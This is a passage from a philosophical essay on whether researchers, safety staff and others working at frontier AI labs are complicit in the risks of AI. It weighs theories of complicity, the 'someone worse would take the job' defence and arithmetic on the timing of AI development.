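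The fourth runs the lab's payroll. The lab needs someone to do this, but almost any bookkeeper could. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, discusses a similar case in which a large shop sells dresses made by child slaves. The shop would reconsider only if fewer than 10,000 people a year bought them, and a million do. Katz argues, partly from Wright's test, that one more customer still contributes. But the contribution is tiny, and he concludes that complicity alone usually won't show that buying from such companies is wrong all things considered. The bookkeeper's position is similar, though she contributes every month.

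| Person | Kutz | Gardner | Lepora and Goodin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | Accountable for the release | Accomplice, or a principal if building the system is the wrong | Heavily complicit, or a co-principal |
| Safety researcher | Accountable for the release | Accomplice if her tests helped the lab to release it, unless she can justify them | Complicit if they helped, though perhaps right on balance |
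| Academic | Not a participant | Contributed; knowledge still matters | Contributed, perhaps a lot; blameless if he couldn't have known |
| Payroll employee | Accountable if she means to do her part in the lab's work | Accomplice if her work helped | Slightly complicit |

The accounts disagree most about the bookkeeper and the academic. Kutz's principle covers the bookkeeper, who is part of the group, but not the academic, who isn't. Gardner, Lepora and Goodin can count both as contributors, and the academic may have contributed far more. Their approach suits AI better, because many of the ideas in a lab's systems came from people the lab never employed. Kutz can reply that someone can be accountable in some form without deserving much blame, and that the bookkeeper may only need to give some thought to whom she works for.

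In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Pauer-Studer (2018) suggests that people can be complicit because their professional role depends on the principles that make up the organisation. This offers another way to distinguish the lab's employees, since it would put the pretraining researcher closer to the wrong than the bookkeeper, whose job would be much the same at a furniture company.

### What the wrong would be

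All these verdicts assume that the lab did something wrong. Nobody is complicit in a permissible act, and many people who build frontier AI believe that building it is permissible. Calling them complicit without addressing that belief assumes the conclusion. This problem is more serious than any dispute about causes, because even a perfect theory of complicity couldn't resolve it.

The wrong in question is most plausibly imposing a serious risk of death on people who haven't agreed to it. In a paper dated the day before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström compares the release to a taxi ride. The driver reaches a bridge that is starting to lift and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. A new AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but the possible loss is also far greater,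 nobody has a reliable figure for the risk, and AI developers, unlike the driver, don't ask the people they put at risk.

GPT-5 didn't kill everyone, but a good outcome doesn't prove the risk was acceptable. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos studied whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but their report still recommended further work.

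Consent is harder to apply to AI than in the taxi example. If each of eight billion people could veto a project, nobody could build anything that affected them all. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which well-informed voters treat AI risk as a central issue. He saw no such elections in 2025.

One reply is that the benefits justify the risk. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that everyone alive will die anyway unless artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do whatever human minds can) finds a way to prevent it. In his view, extinction would only bring those deaths forward, so AGI is worth a substantial risk. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* adds that people may need AI to protect them from engineered diseases, asteroids and ecological collapse. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson,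 whom Häggström cites, would accept a 2% chance of extinction partly for reasons like these.

Decker's argument might persuade an old man to take the gamble for himself, but it gives him no right to take it for a child with eighty years ahead of her, and it leaves out everyone not yet born. The argument from other dangers is better, because doing without AI would also expose people to risks they never agreed to. But its strength depends on how large those risks are and whether a slower, safer approach could provide the same protection.

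The size of the risk also depends on how often labs take it. Häggström warns against applying Aaronson's 2% to each release separately. If every new model carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

A lab can also reply that it takes reasonable care, as a surgeon does. But surgeons can point to accepted standards, and their patients sign a consent form. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management (2026)* lists two relevant unsolved problems. One is how to define acceptable risk for frontier systems in a way that relates to actual harms. The other is how to track risk that builds up across the industry when some developers measure marginal risk, meaning the risk one system adds to what already exists. A lab that measures only marginal risk can find that its model adds little because rivals have released similar ones,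 which is another version of the excuse that it would have happened anyway. The lack of a standard doesn't prove that any lab is careless, but it makes a claim of reasonable care hard to check.

Häggström puts the present risk at 10% or more and concludes that the labs' conduct is impermissible. If the risk is that high, he seems right, since Decker's gamble would need the agreement of the people it might kill. If the risk is one in a billion, there may be no wrong for anyone to be complicit in. The disagreement is mostly about the size of the risk, which can't be worked out from a theory of complicity.

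Some employees can't use this objection, because they already believe their lab is acting recklessly. Having conceded the wrong, they can only claim that they make no difference to it. People can also be complicit in smaller wrongs that hardly anyone would defend. An engineer who helps her lab conceal a bad test result can't excuse herself by saying that philosophers disagree about frontier AI.

### People who could not have known

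Lepora and Goodin hold that ignorance excuses someone only if that person couldn't have known, or couldn't reasonably have been expected to find out. They ask first what the person could have discovered, and then how much time and effort the person should have spent on it. Someone who could have discovered nothing bears no responsibility or blame, however large their contribution.

Linnainmaa, who worked out backpropagation in 1970 to study rounding errors, is about as clearly blameless as anyone could be. Hinton's case in 1986 is less clear because of Turing's warning, though Hinton's claim to feel no guilty regret seems fair. By 2017, the inventors of the transformer could have read warnings about superhuman AI, but they had little reason to connect those warnings with the translation program they were trying to improve.

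Ignorance has been a much weaker defence since May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 25%, according to Häggström. An employee who never looked into the matter is culpably ignorant if anyone is. It is less clear whether the same is true of one who studied the arguments carefully but wrongly concluded that the work was justified.

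Developers may also have to foresee what other people will do with their work. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility (2024)* argues that companies making civilian AI bear some responsibility for its reasonably foreseeable use in war, and must take practical steps to reduce that use. By that standard, an academic who publishes a general method today has more to consider than one who published in 1986.

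Kutz may be less forgiving of ignorance. Levine illustrates Kutz's view with someone who buys shares in a company whose negligence kills people. On this view, the shareholder has a moral problem even if he had no reason to know about the negligence. If that is right, people can owe something for a harm without deserving blame for it. A scientist who learns that his old method has become dangerous might owe the public a warning, or some help in making it safer. If he keeps publishing improvements to the method, he can no longer plead ignorance for those.

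## Taking the job so that someone worse does not

An engineer can accept that she would be complicit in what a lab does and still argue that she ought to join it, because the lab might otherwise hire someone who cares less about safety, and more people might get hurt. This is a stronger claim than Hinton's excuse that his work made almost no difference, because she says that hers makes things better.

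The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the standard example in 1973. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, a family to support and few prospects. He could have a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to a man with no scruples who would pursue the research zealously. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much well-being they produce, would tell George to take the job, because he could support his family and the weapons would be developed more slowly.

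Williams thought George's integrity gave him a strong reason to refuse. George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is. If he has to drop it whenever somebody else's plans make that useful, he is hardly living by his own commitments.

Williams accepted that people may sometimes do harm to prevent something worse. In his other example, a traveller called Jim can save 19 captives by shooting a twentieth, who would die anyway. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, points out that Williams thought Jim probably ought to shoot. Williams objected that nobody could discover this "just by asking the utilitarian's questions", which make the case look easy and leave Jim nothing to agonise over.

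Two years later Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). One of his examples was a scientist who develops chemical weapons and says that someone else would if he didn't. Glover named the opposite attitude the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover was wary of this principle because someone who cares more about staying out of an evil than about how much of it there is may be putting his own virtue ahead of the victims. Refusing can have useful side effects, such as encouraging others to refuse. A utilitarian can count these in favour of George's refusal, but the harm his zealous rival would do may outweigh them.

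### Would the victims want her to take it?

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found 80,000 Hours, went further than defending people like George and argued that someone who wants to do good should often choose a well-paid job in a "morally controversial" industry, such as oil, arms or parts of finance, and give much of the pay away. He was ranking careers by how much they help others, and did not say anyone had a duty to take such a job.

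In MacAskill's main example, Sophie could become an engineer at a petrochemical company. Many people want the job, so if she turns it down, someone else will take it. Carbon dioxide harms everyone slightly, and the harm depends on total emissions. Her replacement would probably cause at least as many emissions as she would, and she might cause fewer because she cares about the damage. So nobody is worse off if she takes the job, and the people who receive her donations are better off. MacAskill imagines asking the world's poorest people, who suffer most from climate change, what Sophie should do. He thinks every one of them would tell her to take the job if they understood the facts. He concludes that she is more like Jim than like a surgeon who kills one patient to give his organs to five others.

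This argument works only if the same people suffer either way. A trader who speculates on wheat makes different trades from her replacement and so hurts different people, who would not ask her to take the job. To defend her, MacAskill relies on the difference between intending harm and merely foreseeing it. If she avoids the most damaging trades, she resembles someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If she does as much damage as her replacement, she resembles a pilot who bombs an ammunition factory knowing that some civilians nearby will die, and her donations must do far more good than her trades do harm to justify taking the job.

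If an AI system could kill everyone, the same eight billion people would be in danger whichever lab built it, so each of them should prefer that the more careful lab build it. Smaller harms, such as fraud and lost jobs, would fall on different people depending on whose product came first.

MacAskill challenges his critics with two historical figures. He says that anyone who objects to harmful jobs must explain why Oskar Schindler acted well. Schindler ran factories that made mess kits and later ammunition for the German army, but he used the money to save 1,200 Jews and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. MacAskill says that anyone who appeals to integrity must explain why Friedrich Engels acted well. Engels hated his job at his family's textile firm but kept it to pay for Karl Marx's research.

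Neither Schindler nor Engels is a good model for an AI engineer. Schindler helped people partly by doing his job badly. An engineer who wrote bad code on purpose would soon be out of work, and a lab that fell behind on purpose would lose the influence it hopes to gain by leading. So the argument requires careful people to do the dangerous work well. Engels is good evidence that someone can do work he despises without betraying his cause, but running a cotton mill well did not put the world in danger.

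### Hit men and camp guards

MacAskill excludes careers he calls "reprehensible", such as hit man, concentration camp guard, drug dealer and child trafficker. He thinks that a morally sensitive person could hardly bring herself to do such work, and that doing it would discourage others from giving. He adds that the moral reasons against such work, apart from its consequences, are much stronger.

*If you want to do the most good*, an article that advises altruists to think twice about Wall Street, argues that the practical reasons don't separate the two groups. Plenty of people who do terrible things think of themselves as good. The Colombian drug lord Pablo Escobar built houses, schools and health centres, and probably saw himself as a national hero. Reputation doesn't separate the groups either, since many people despised bankers after the financial crisis, while an alarming number of Mexican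 teenagers said in surveys that they wanted to be drug dealers or hit men.

In a comment on that article, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed a better distinction. Reprehensible careers involve acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of rights, whereas bankers who obey the law do harm only indirectly, if at all. The article's author replied that some cases would still be unclear. For example, if ten hit men each gave the same victim a dose of poison too small to kill him on its own, their job would still be reprehensible.

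Chappell's distinction seems right as far as it goes, but it doesn't follow from MacAskill's argument. A camp guard who is kinder than his replacement makes no prisoner worse off, and the prisoners might well ask him to stay. Only a separate rule about rights excludes him, and a strict version of that rule might also have kept Schindler out of his factories. So the exclusion is reasonable, but not principled in the form MacAskill gave it. Much depends on which group frontier AI belongs to. If building it imposes a serious risk of death on people who never agreed to it, as Häggström argues, an engineer can't justify the work merely by being better than the next candidate.

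80,000 Hours later became more cautious. *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which MacAskill co-wrote and 80,000 Hours first published in June 2017, advises against nearly all careers whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even when the benefits seem larger. The work may violate people's rights, and it can damage the worker's character and the reputation of any movement she belongs to. People who think they have found an unusually large benefit have usually overestimated it, especially if they also gain from the job. There is often a similar, harmless job that is almost as good. Weapons development, George's line of work, is on the list of jobs that these reasons probably rule out. The article also cites Schindler, but now as an exception for emergencies.

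The article suggests that many moral philosophers would accept a serious harm if the benefits were about 100 times as large. People who care mostly about consequences might accept ten times, and stricter people might want more than 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, two to five times may be enough. These ratios can be applied to George's kind of choice by counting the harm he prevents as the benefit. If he would do harm C and his replacement would do harm D, the benefit is D − C, and for this to be k times the harm he does,

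D = (1 + k) × C

His replacement would have to be 101 times as harmful to meet the main standard, and three to six times as harmful to meet the lenient one. A lab that is half as dangerous as its rival meets neither. These standards are probably too strict when the same people face the danger either way, because they would sensibly choose the smaller danger however small the difference. But people who take rights seriously will want the careful party to be much better than the alternative.

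### When the next in line is worse

Wisor (2014), in *The moral problem of worse actors*, treats George's predicament as a common one that companies and governments face too. Human rights campaigners pressed Talisman, an oil company, to leave Sudan, where oil revenue funded the government's war against rebels in the south. Talisman sold its stake to an Indian company that cared less about campaigners' opinions and was less likely to look after workers and the environment.

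Wisor defines the problem by several conditions:

- A reasonably decent party is considering an act that would ordinarily be wrong.
- A worse party intends to do it if the first does not.
- The results would then be much worse.
- The first party can easily and reliably foresee all this.
- Only one party can do it at a time.

Wisor rejects two simple answers. The first is that other people's future acts never matter. George would then have to refuse even if his rival would develop a weapon that kills hundreds of millions. The second is that only consequences matter. Wisor considers this absurd because a commander ordered to massacre 1,000 innocent villagers would have to do it if his deputy would otherwise kill the same 1,000 and also break one other person's finger.

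A consequentialist could reply that a real commander's refusal might inspire others, or could accept the conclusion. Wisor admits that he can't persuade people who firmly hold either extreme view. But the example is also a problem for MacAskill. Nobody is worse off if the commander leads the massacre, and the person with the finger would ask him to do it. MacAskill can't object that the commander kills on purpose, because Jim does too. So an act can leave nobody worse off and still be wrong.

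Wisor himself thinks the act becomes permissible, and eventually perhaps obligatory, as the results of leaving it to the worse party get worse. He thinks it remains objectionable even then, and that nobody is ever obliged to do the most terrible things. He doesn't say how much worse the other party's results must be, but he says people should give a worse rival less weight the less sure they are that it would step in.

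The worse rival may not exist. Wisor mentions that opponents of abolishing the British slave trade argued other nations would take over Britain's share. The prime minister, William Pitt, replied that the French were busy with a rebellion in the Caribbean and that other countries lacked the money to expand. Abolition's opponents had apparently not checked whether any country was ready to replace Britain, though their argument sounded realistic.

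### Anthropic's bet

Anthropic makes the best-known version of this argument in AI. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, acknowledges that Anthropic is building a technology it thinks might be one of the most dangerous in history. It calls this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei likewise calls the passage humanity is entering "inevitable".

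In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was joining the company to work on that document. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he mostly studied the risks of AI. He puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future at 10% or more, and he doesn't think its medical and economic benefits justify such a risk. In his view the only viable reasons for trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop it anyways". He adds that this defence has bad versions, such as wanting to be part of the action.

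Anthropic's bet fits Wisor's conditions badly, because more than one company can build frontier AI at a time. Researchers who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI carried on without them. Wisor explicitly sets aside cases in which harms add up, such as a war zone where each new arms dealer puts more weapons into people's hands, and a new lab looks more like that dealer than like George.

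Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that three labs each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

If three labs each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 14.3%. If a careful lab with a 2% chance replaces one of them, the total falls to 11.6%. If it joins them as a fourth, the total rises to 16.0%, even though it is the safest of the four. To keep the total from rising, the newcomer would have to reduce each of the other labs' chances from 5% to about 4.4%.

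The case for Anthropic therefore depends mostly on how it affects other labs. According to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated 2024), Anthropic's policy of tying safety precautions to its models' abilities seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. Anthropic also draws some resources away from its rivals. But if Anthropic makes its rivals hurry, that could easily cancel a modest improvement in their safety policies.

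Carlsmith tests this by imagining the industry with and without Anthropic. He feels worse about the world without it, though he is less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm. He notes that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some of them might do safety research at other labs or advise governments.

The bet also requires the better party to stay better. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a critique from September 2025, says the company moved from internal research and cautious demonstrations towards selling models to Amazon and the military. Carlsmith reports some evidence that early investors believed Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier, which it now does. He also thinks its earlier reluctance was genuine, since it took costly steps to hold back. If he is right, Anthropic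 meant to hold back but gave way to competition, and anyone who joins a lab because it is more careful should expect the same pressure to continue.

### What the job does to the lab and the person

An individual engineer may fit Wisor's conditions better than her company does, because only one person can fill a given post. In a reply to Ellen's *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, a commenter argues that people who worry about safety should take even capability jobs, because otherwise someone without their concerns would do the work about as well. People who work together tend to come to believe similar things, so each worried employee makes the whole lab a little more worried. Colleagues may also listen more to an engineer who talks about extinction than to a safety specialist whose job is to talk about it. The engineer may see dangerous projects that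 the safety team never hears about.

Taking the job to keep out someone worse only works if the engineer improves the lab's safety more than she improves its models. 80,000 Hours doubts that replaceability helps much here, because the lab's first choice will probably do the work better than the next candidate, and harmful work does more harm when it is done well. 80,000 Hours also says that criticism carries far more weight when it comes from a high performer. An engineer who hopes to change a lab from within therefore gains influence over her colleagues largely by being good at the work she is worried about.

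The record of such influence is mixed. In spring 2024 several senior safety researchers left OpenAI, complaining of a lack of support. The company had publicly promised their work 20% of its computing power but reportedly never delivered it, and it dissolved the team after they left. But 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* reports that OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities won meaningful clarifications and commitments. That page invites lab staff to seek career advice, so it naturally mentions successes. Employees seem able to change some policies, but there is little sign that they can slow a lab down when its business depends on speed.

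Remmelt Ellen thinks even safety researchers should stay away from the leading AI labs. Managers can order them to do work they never agreed to, and long hours among well-paid colleagues make it hard to keep an independent view. Their research can make the models easier to sell, and their presence helps a lab recruit idealists and win over politicians. Ellen would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join. This reverses the worse-actor argument, since a lab staffed by worse people might move more slowly and enjoy less public trust, but it might also build something more dangerous. The leading labs already have enough talent to make progress without the people Ellen hopes to keep out, so his proposal seems likely to reduce their caution more than their speed.

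His argument is stronger against capability jobs than against safety jobs. 80,000 Hours disagrees with him about safety research, but it also recommends avoiding most other roles at these companies unless the applicant trusts the leadership enough to want the company to succeed. Someone who secures a model against theft probably reduces the danger whichever company employs her. Carlsmith likewise thinks a person can rightly work on safety at a company that does more harm than good overall.

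Money can also change the person who takes the job. These companies pay employees partly in shares, which lose value if the company decides to stop. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked Carlsmith why he would accept shares when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to accept them for now, partly to donate more and partly for his own freedom and family, but to keep the question open. Another Anthropic employee said that the shares hardly affected their decisions, and someone answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Another view in the discussion was that having friends and colleagues who all share the same beliefs may distort judgment more than money does. That seems plausible, and giving up the shares would not remove that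 influence.

### What the better party still owes

Wisor thinks that someone who rightly takes George's job has extra duties because the work remains objectionable, including a duty to say so openly. Carlsmith has done this more fully than most people in his position. He wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

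Another duty is to compensate the victims. George might give part of his salary to organisations that help survivors of war. An AI company could similarly help people who lose their jobs or savings because of its products. But no one could compensate the victims of human extinction, so for that risk, the largest, the only duty left is to prevent the harm.

Wisor also says that the better party must work for rules that would make the dilemma rarer. If every country banned George's weapons and enforced the ban, he would not have to worry about a more zealous chemist. Anthropic has supported transparency laws and limits on chip exports. Amodei writes that such measures "are not enough", though they had felt like all that was possible. A company that justifies its work by pointing to reckless rivals has a particular obligation to support rules that would restrain them, even if those rules would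 also restrain the company.

The last duty is integrity, which Wisor understands differently from Williams. George can keep his integrity in the weapons laboratory if he still gives weight to his reasons for refusing. If he collects promotions and bonuses and then moves to a worse weapons company, he is giving those reasons no weight. Someone who takes them seriously will sometimes refuse, so it is fair to ask an AI company what would make it stop.

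Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and readers asked him what would show that it had arrived. One quoted an interview in which Holden Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, answered a similar question. Karnofsky said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he couldn't tell what it wanted, his decision would depend on what a pause could accomplish. A company that expects its rivals to carry on will usually conclude that a pause would accomplish very little.

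## Hastening something that is coming anyway

Hastening something inevitable can still be wrong. If a pause by one lab would only postpone a dangerous AI system, then work at that lab only brings the system forward, and some people think this alone excuses the engineers who work there. But the same reasoning would excuse murder, since everyone dies and a killing only hastens the death. Nobody accepts that defence, because the victim loses the years in between.

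How much a killer takes depends on how many years the victim loses and what those years would have been like. Someone who shoots a healthy woman of 20 takes about sixty years from her, while a nurse who switches off a dying man's ventilator an hour early takes an hour. An earlier date can also be a benefit. If a vaccine arrives a year early, it may save thousands of people who would have died waiting for it. So even if something is inevitable, making it arrive earlier can be good, bad or trivial, depending on what the time was worth.

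### Sliding the whole curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord offers a way to work this out using a graph, with time along the bottom and the value of human life at each moment up the side. Value can mean happiness, knowledge or anything else that can be roughly added up over time. The area under the curve is the total value of humanity's future. An "advancement" slides the whole curve to the left, so that everything happens a little sooner than it would have.

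Whether this is an improvement depends on what eventually ends humanity. If the end has a fixed date, for example because the sun burns out, an advancement skips a short period at today's level and adds an equally long one at the final level. The gain is roughly

(final value per year − present value per year) × years advanced

But if people bring about their own end, perhaps with a technology they are bound to invent, the end moves forward too. Humanity then skips a period at today's level and gets nothing in return, so the loss is roughly

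present value per year × years advanced

Suppose a year of humanity's existence is worth 1 unit now and will be worth 10 at the end. Moving everything forward by a year gains 9 units if the end date stays fixed, but loses 1 if the end also comes a year sooner. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares the loss to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song. He thinks economists have mostly missed this because they often assume that progress continues forever, so there is no end to bring forward.

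Ord's framework also implies a limit on how much harm or good a replaceable discovery can do. A breakthrough that permanently raised the pace of progress could have an enormous effect. But if somebody else would have made it later, the first discoverer only caused an advancement, meaning that the same progress came earlier. Ord's example is farming, which began independently in at least five parts of the world. To that extent the excuse is sound, since people who hasten something inevitable are responsible only for the effects of its happening sooner, though those effects may still matter a great deal.

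In the simplest form of Ord's model, science, law, morals and institutions all advance together, but capability research advances only one of them. If AI systems become more able a year early while legislatures and safety researchers keep to their old timetable, the curve changes shape instead of just shifting earlier. Ord calls the choice of which kinds of progress to speed up "differential progress". He warns that if advancing everything would be bad and advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the remaining parts is probably even worse. He doesn't apply this to AI, but capability research is an obvious candidate for one of those remaining parts.

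Ord allows one important exception. An advancement that skips some of the danger in the period it cuts out could be good, even if people bring about their own end. *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues that humanity is now advanced enough to build doomsday weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth would shorten that dangerous phase. This is a reasonable argument for getting richer, but it supports faster AI only if AI removes more danger than it adds, which is disputed.

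### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) considered a similar question about delay. He estimated how many people could live around the stars in our part of the universe. By his most cautious figure, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling there, which sounds like an overwhelming argument for speed.

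Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today can change the date of settlement by a few decades at most. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of more than ten million years, since 1% of even one billion years is ten million. For a utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible, he wrote, reducing such risks should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

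The argument assumes that creating additional happy people is good, and that their happiness counts as much as anyone's. Many philosophers instead hold a "person-affecting" view, that what matters is how things go for people who exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that someone with this view has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people alive now will die of old age before advanced technology can save them.

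He worked out that balance more than twenty years later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison of AI development to Russian roulette and prefers the example of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing the operation isn't safe either. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

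(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

This figure compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, but hardly anyone faces that choice. For a researcher who brings AI forward or a lab considering a pause, the relevant comparison is between launching now and launching somewhat later.

### Sixty million deaths a year

About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year. Suppose that AI, if it didn't kill everyone, would prevent nearly all these deaths as soon as it arrived. This is roughly the hope for which Barnett and colleagues want to hasten it. A year's delay would then cost 60 million lives. It would be justified, for people now alive, only if it saved at least as many by making extinction less likely. The break-even reduction in risk is

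60 million / 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points

Delaying AI by a year would be worth it if that cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, but not if it cut the risk only to 9.5%. The same calculation works for shorter periods. An average researcher who brings AI forward by 50 minutes would save about 6,000 people if all goes well. But if losing that time raises the risk of extinction by one in a million, it would cause 8,000 deaths on average.

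The break-even figure depends on the assumptions. It would fall by half if AI prevented only half of all deaths, or if the risk of extinction were already about 50%, because half the people an early launch was meant to save would then die in the catastrophe anyway. Most people who die are old, so if AI gave them only ten more years, while extinction would take 40 from the average person, a much smaller reduction in risk would justify a delay. A slow roll-out makes less difference than one might expect, because even if the cures took ten years to reach everybody, a year's delay would still postpone them by a year.

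| Assumption | Reduction in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI prevents nearly all deaths on arrival | 0.75 points |
| AI prevents half of them | 0.38 points |
| The risk of extinction is already about 50% | 0.38 points |
| AI adds ten years to each life it saves, and extinction takes 40 from everyone | 0.19 points |
| Future generations count too, as in Bostrom's 2003 paper | 0.0000001 points |

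The first four rows differ by a factor of four. Counting future generations changes the answer by a factor of millions, so any argument about the best date for AI is mostly about whether to count them.

The figure also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying within the year, and should accept a year's delay for a reduction of only 0.07 points. A patient with a 5% chance of dying this year would want nearly 5 points. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and thinks that giving extra weight to the sick, the old and the poor strengthens the case for speed. But the people who decide when to launch don't usually come from these groups. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), which modeled the same problem earlier, found that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than are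 rational for humanity as a whole.

### How long to wait

The break-even figure can show whether the next year of delay is worthwhile. To find the best total delay, Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year. His formula is

best delay = (1/r) × ln[ p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p is the risk of extinction if AI arrives today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ is the yearly death rate before AI, and m₁ is the death rate afterwards. If the number inside the square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

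Under the formula, the best delay is short when safety work is very fast, because the work is soon finished, and also when it is very slow, because people die while they wait for almost no improvement in safety. A long delay makes sense when the risk is high and the work is slow but effective. In most of the cases Bostrom considers, the best delay is under ten years.

However, his death rate seems too high for short delays. He sets m₀ at 2.5% a year because people have about 40 years left on average. At that rate 200 million people would die each year, more than three times the 170,000 a day (about 62 million a year) he mentions in his introduction. The real rate is lower because most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. Putting a more realistic 0.75% into the same formula changes the advice considerably. The delays below assume that safety work removes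 a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

| Risk if AI arrives today | Best delay with 2.5% dying each year | Best delay with 0.75% dying each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 10% | None | 5 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years |

The last column overstates the longest delays, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but it is more accurate for the first few years. So even someone who cares only about people now alive, and who puts the risk at 10%, as many people at the labs do, could reasonably want AI to come several years later.

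Other critics reject Bostrom's way of counting. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want things that a sum of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. The objection is strong because it doesn't rely on the interests of people who may never exist. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and that he wanted to examine one part of a more complicated morality. Another reader pointed out that AI could go wrong in ways worse than death, such as permanent servitude. Others thought medicine might extend life without superintelligence, and Bostrom agreed that progress there would be a reason to wait longer.

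The arithmetic also leaves out consent. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk could stand for the share of people AI kills. By his simplest model, it would then be worth killing 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that, even though the average life would be slightly longer. In Häggström's analogy, the taxi passengers never agreed to jump the bridge. He regards Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing ahead, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

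### Using up the spare chips

Some people in AI have argued that acceleration can make the world safer, apart from the lives it saves. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates the idea with a hypothetical five-year ban on AI progress. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can train much larger systems. This stock of unused computing power is called a hardware overhang. Progress would jump, and safety researchers would have less time to study each generation of AI before the next. If developers use the chips as they become available, progress is more gradual.

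OpenAI adopted this argument in 2023. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it said the safest combination was short timelines and a slow transition to more powerful systems, partly because there would be less spare computing power.

The argument requires the supply of chips to grow at about the same pace whatever happens in AI. That was roughly true when gamers paid for most graphics chips, but now each success in AI attracts money for more of them. A lab that speeds up AI therefore also speeds up production of the hardware it is supposed to be using up. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, complain in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the argument to justify speed and then rushed to build far more computing hardware.

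Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that using every available chip would prevent a sudden leap. The chips used to train a system are free once training ends, and can then run a great many copies of it. An AI that needs much of the world's computing power might also discover a far more efficient design.

The idea has little historical support. AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies that depend on one important input, as vehicles depend on engines, and found none. This is only modest evidence, because a company can enlarge an AI model much faster than a shipyard can learn to build larger ships. But even if progress did leap after a pause, the leap might not be very large. Five years of Moore's law would make chips only about six times cheaper, whereas the computing power used to train notable models has recently grown about fourfold every year. A dramatic leap would require investors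 to spend heavily as soon as the pause ended.

Even if there is a real overhang, acceleration wouldn't necessarily help. A five-year pause followed by a year of rushed catching up still leaves most of five years to prepare. The delay would be a net loss only if the rushed year did more harm than the years of preparation did good. That could happen if almost all useful safety work requires the newest models, so the overhang argument depends heavily on when safety research is most productive.

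### A few days

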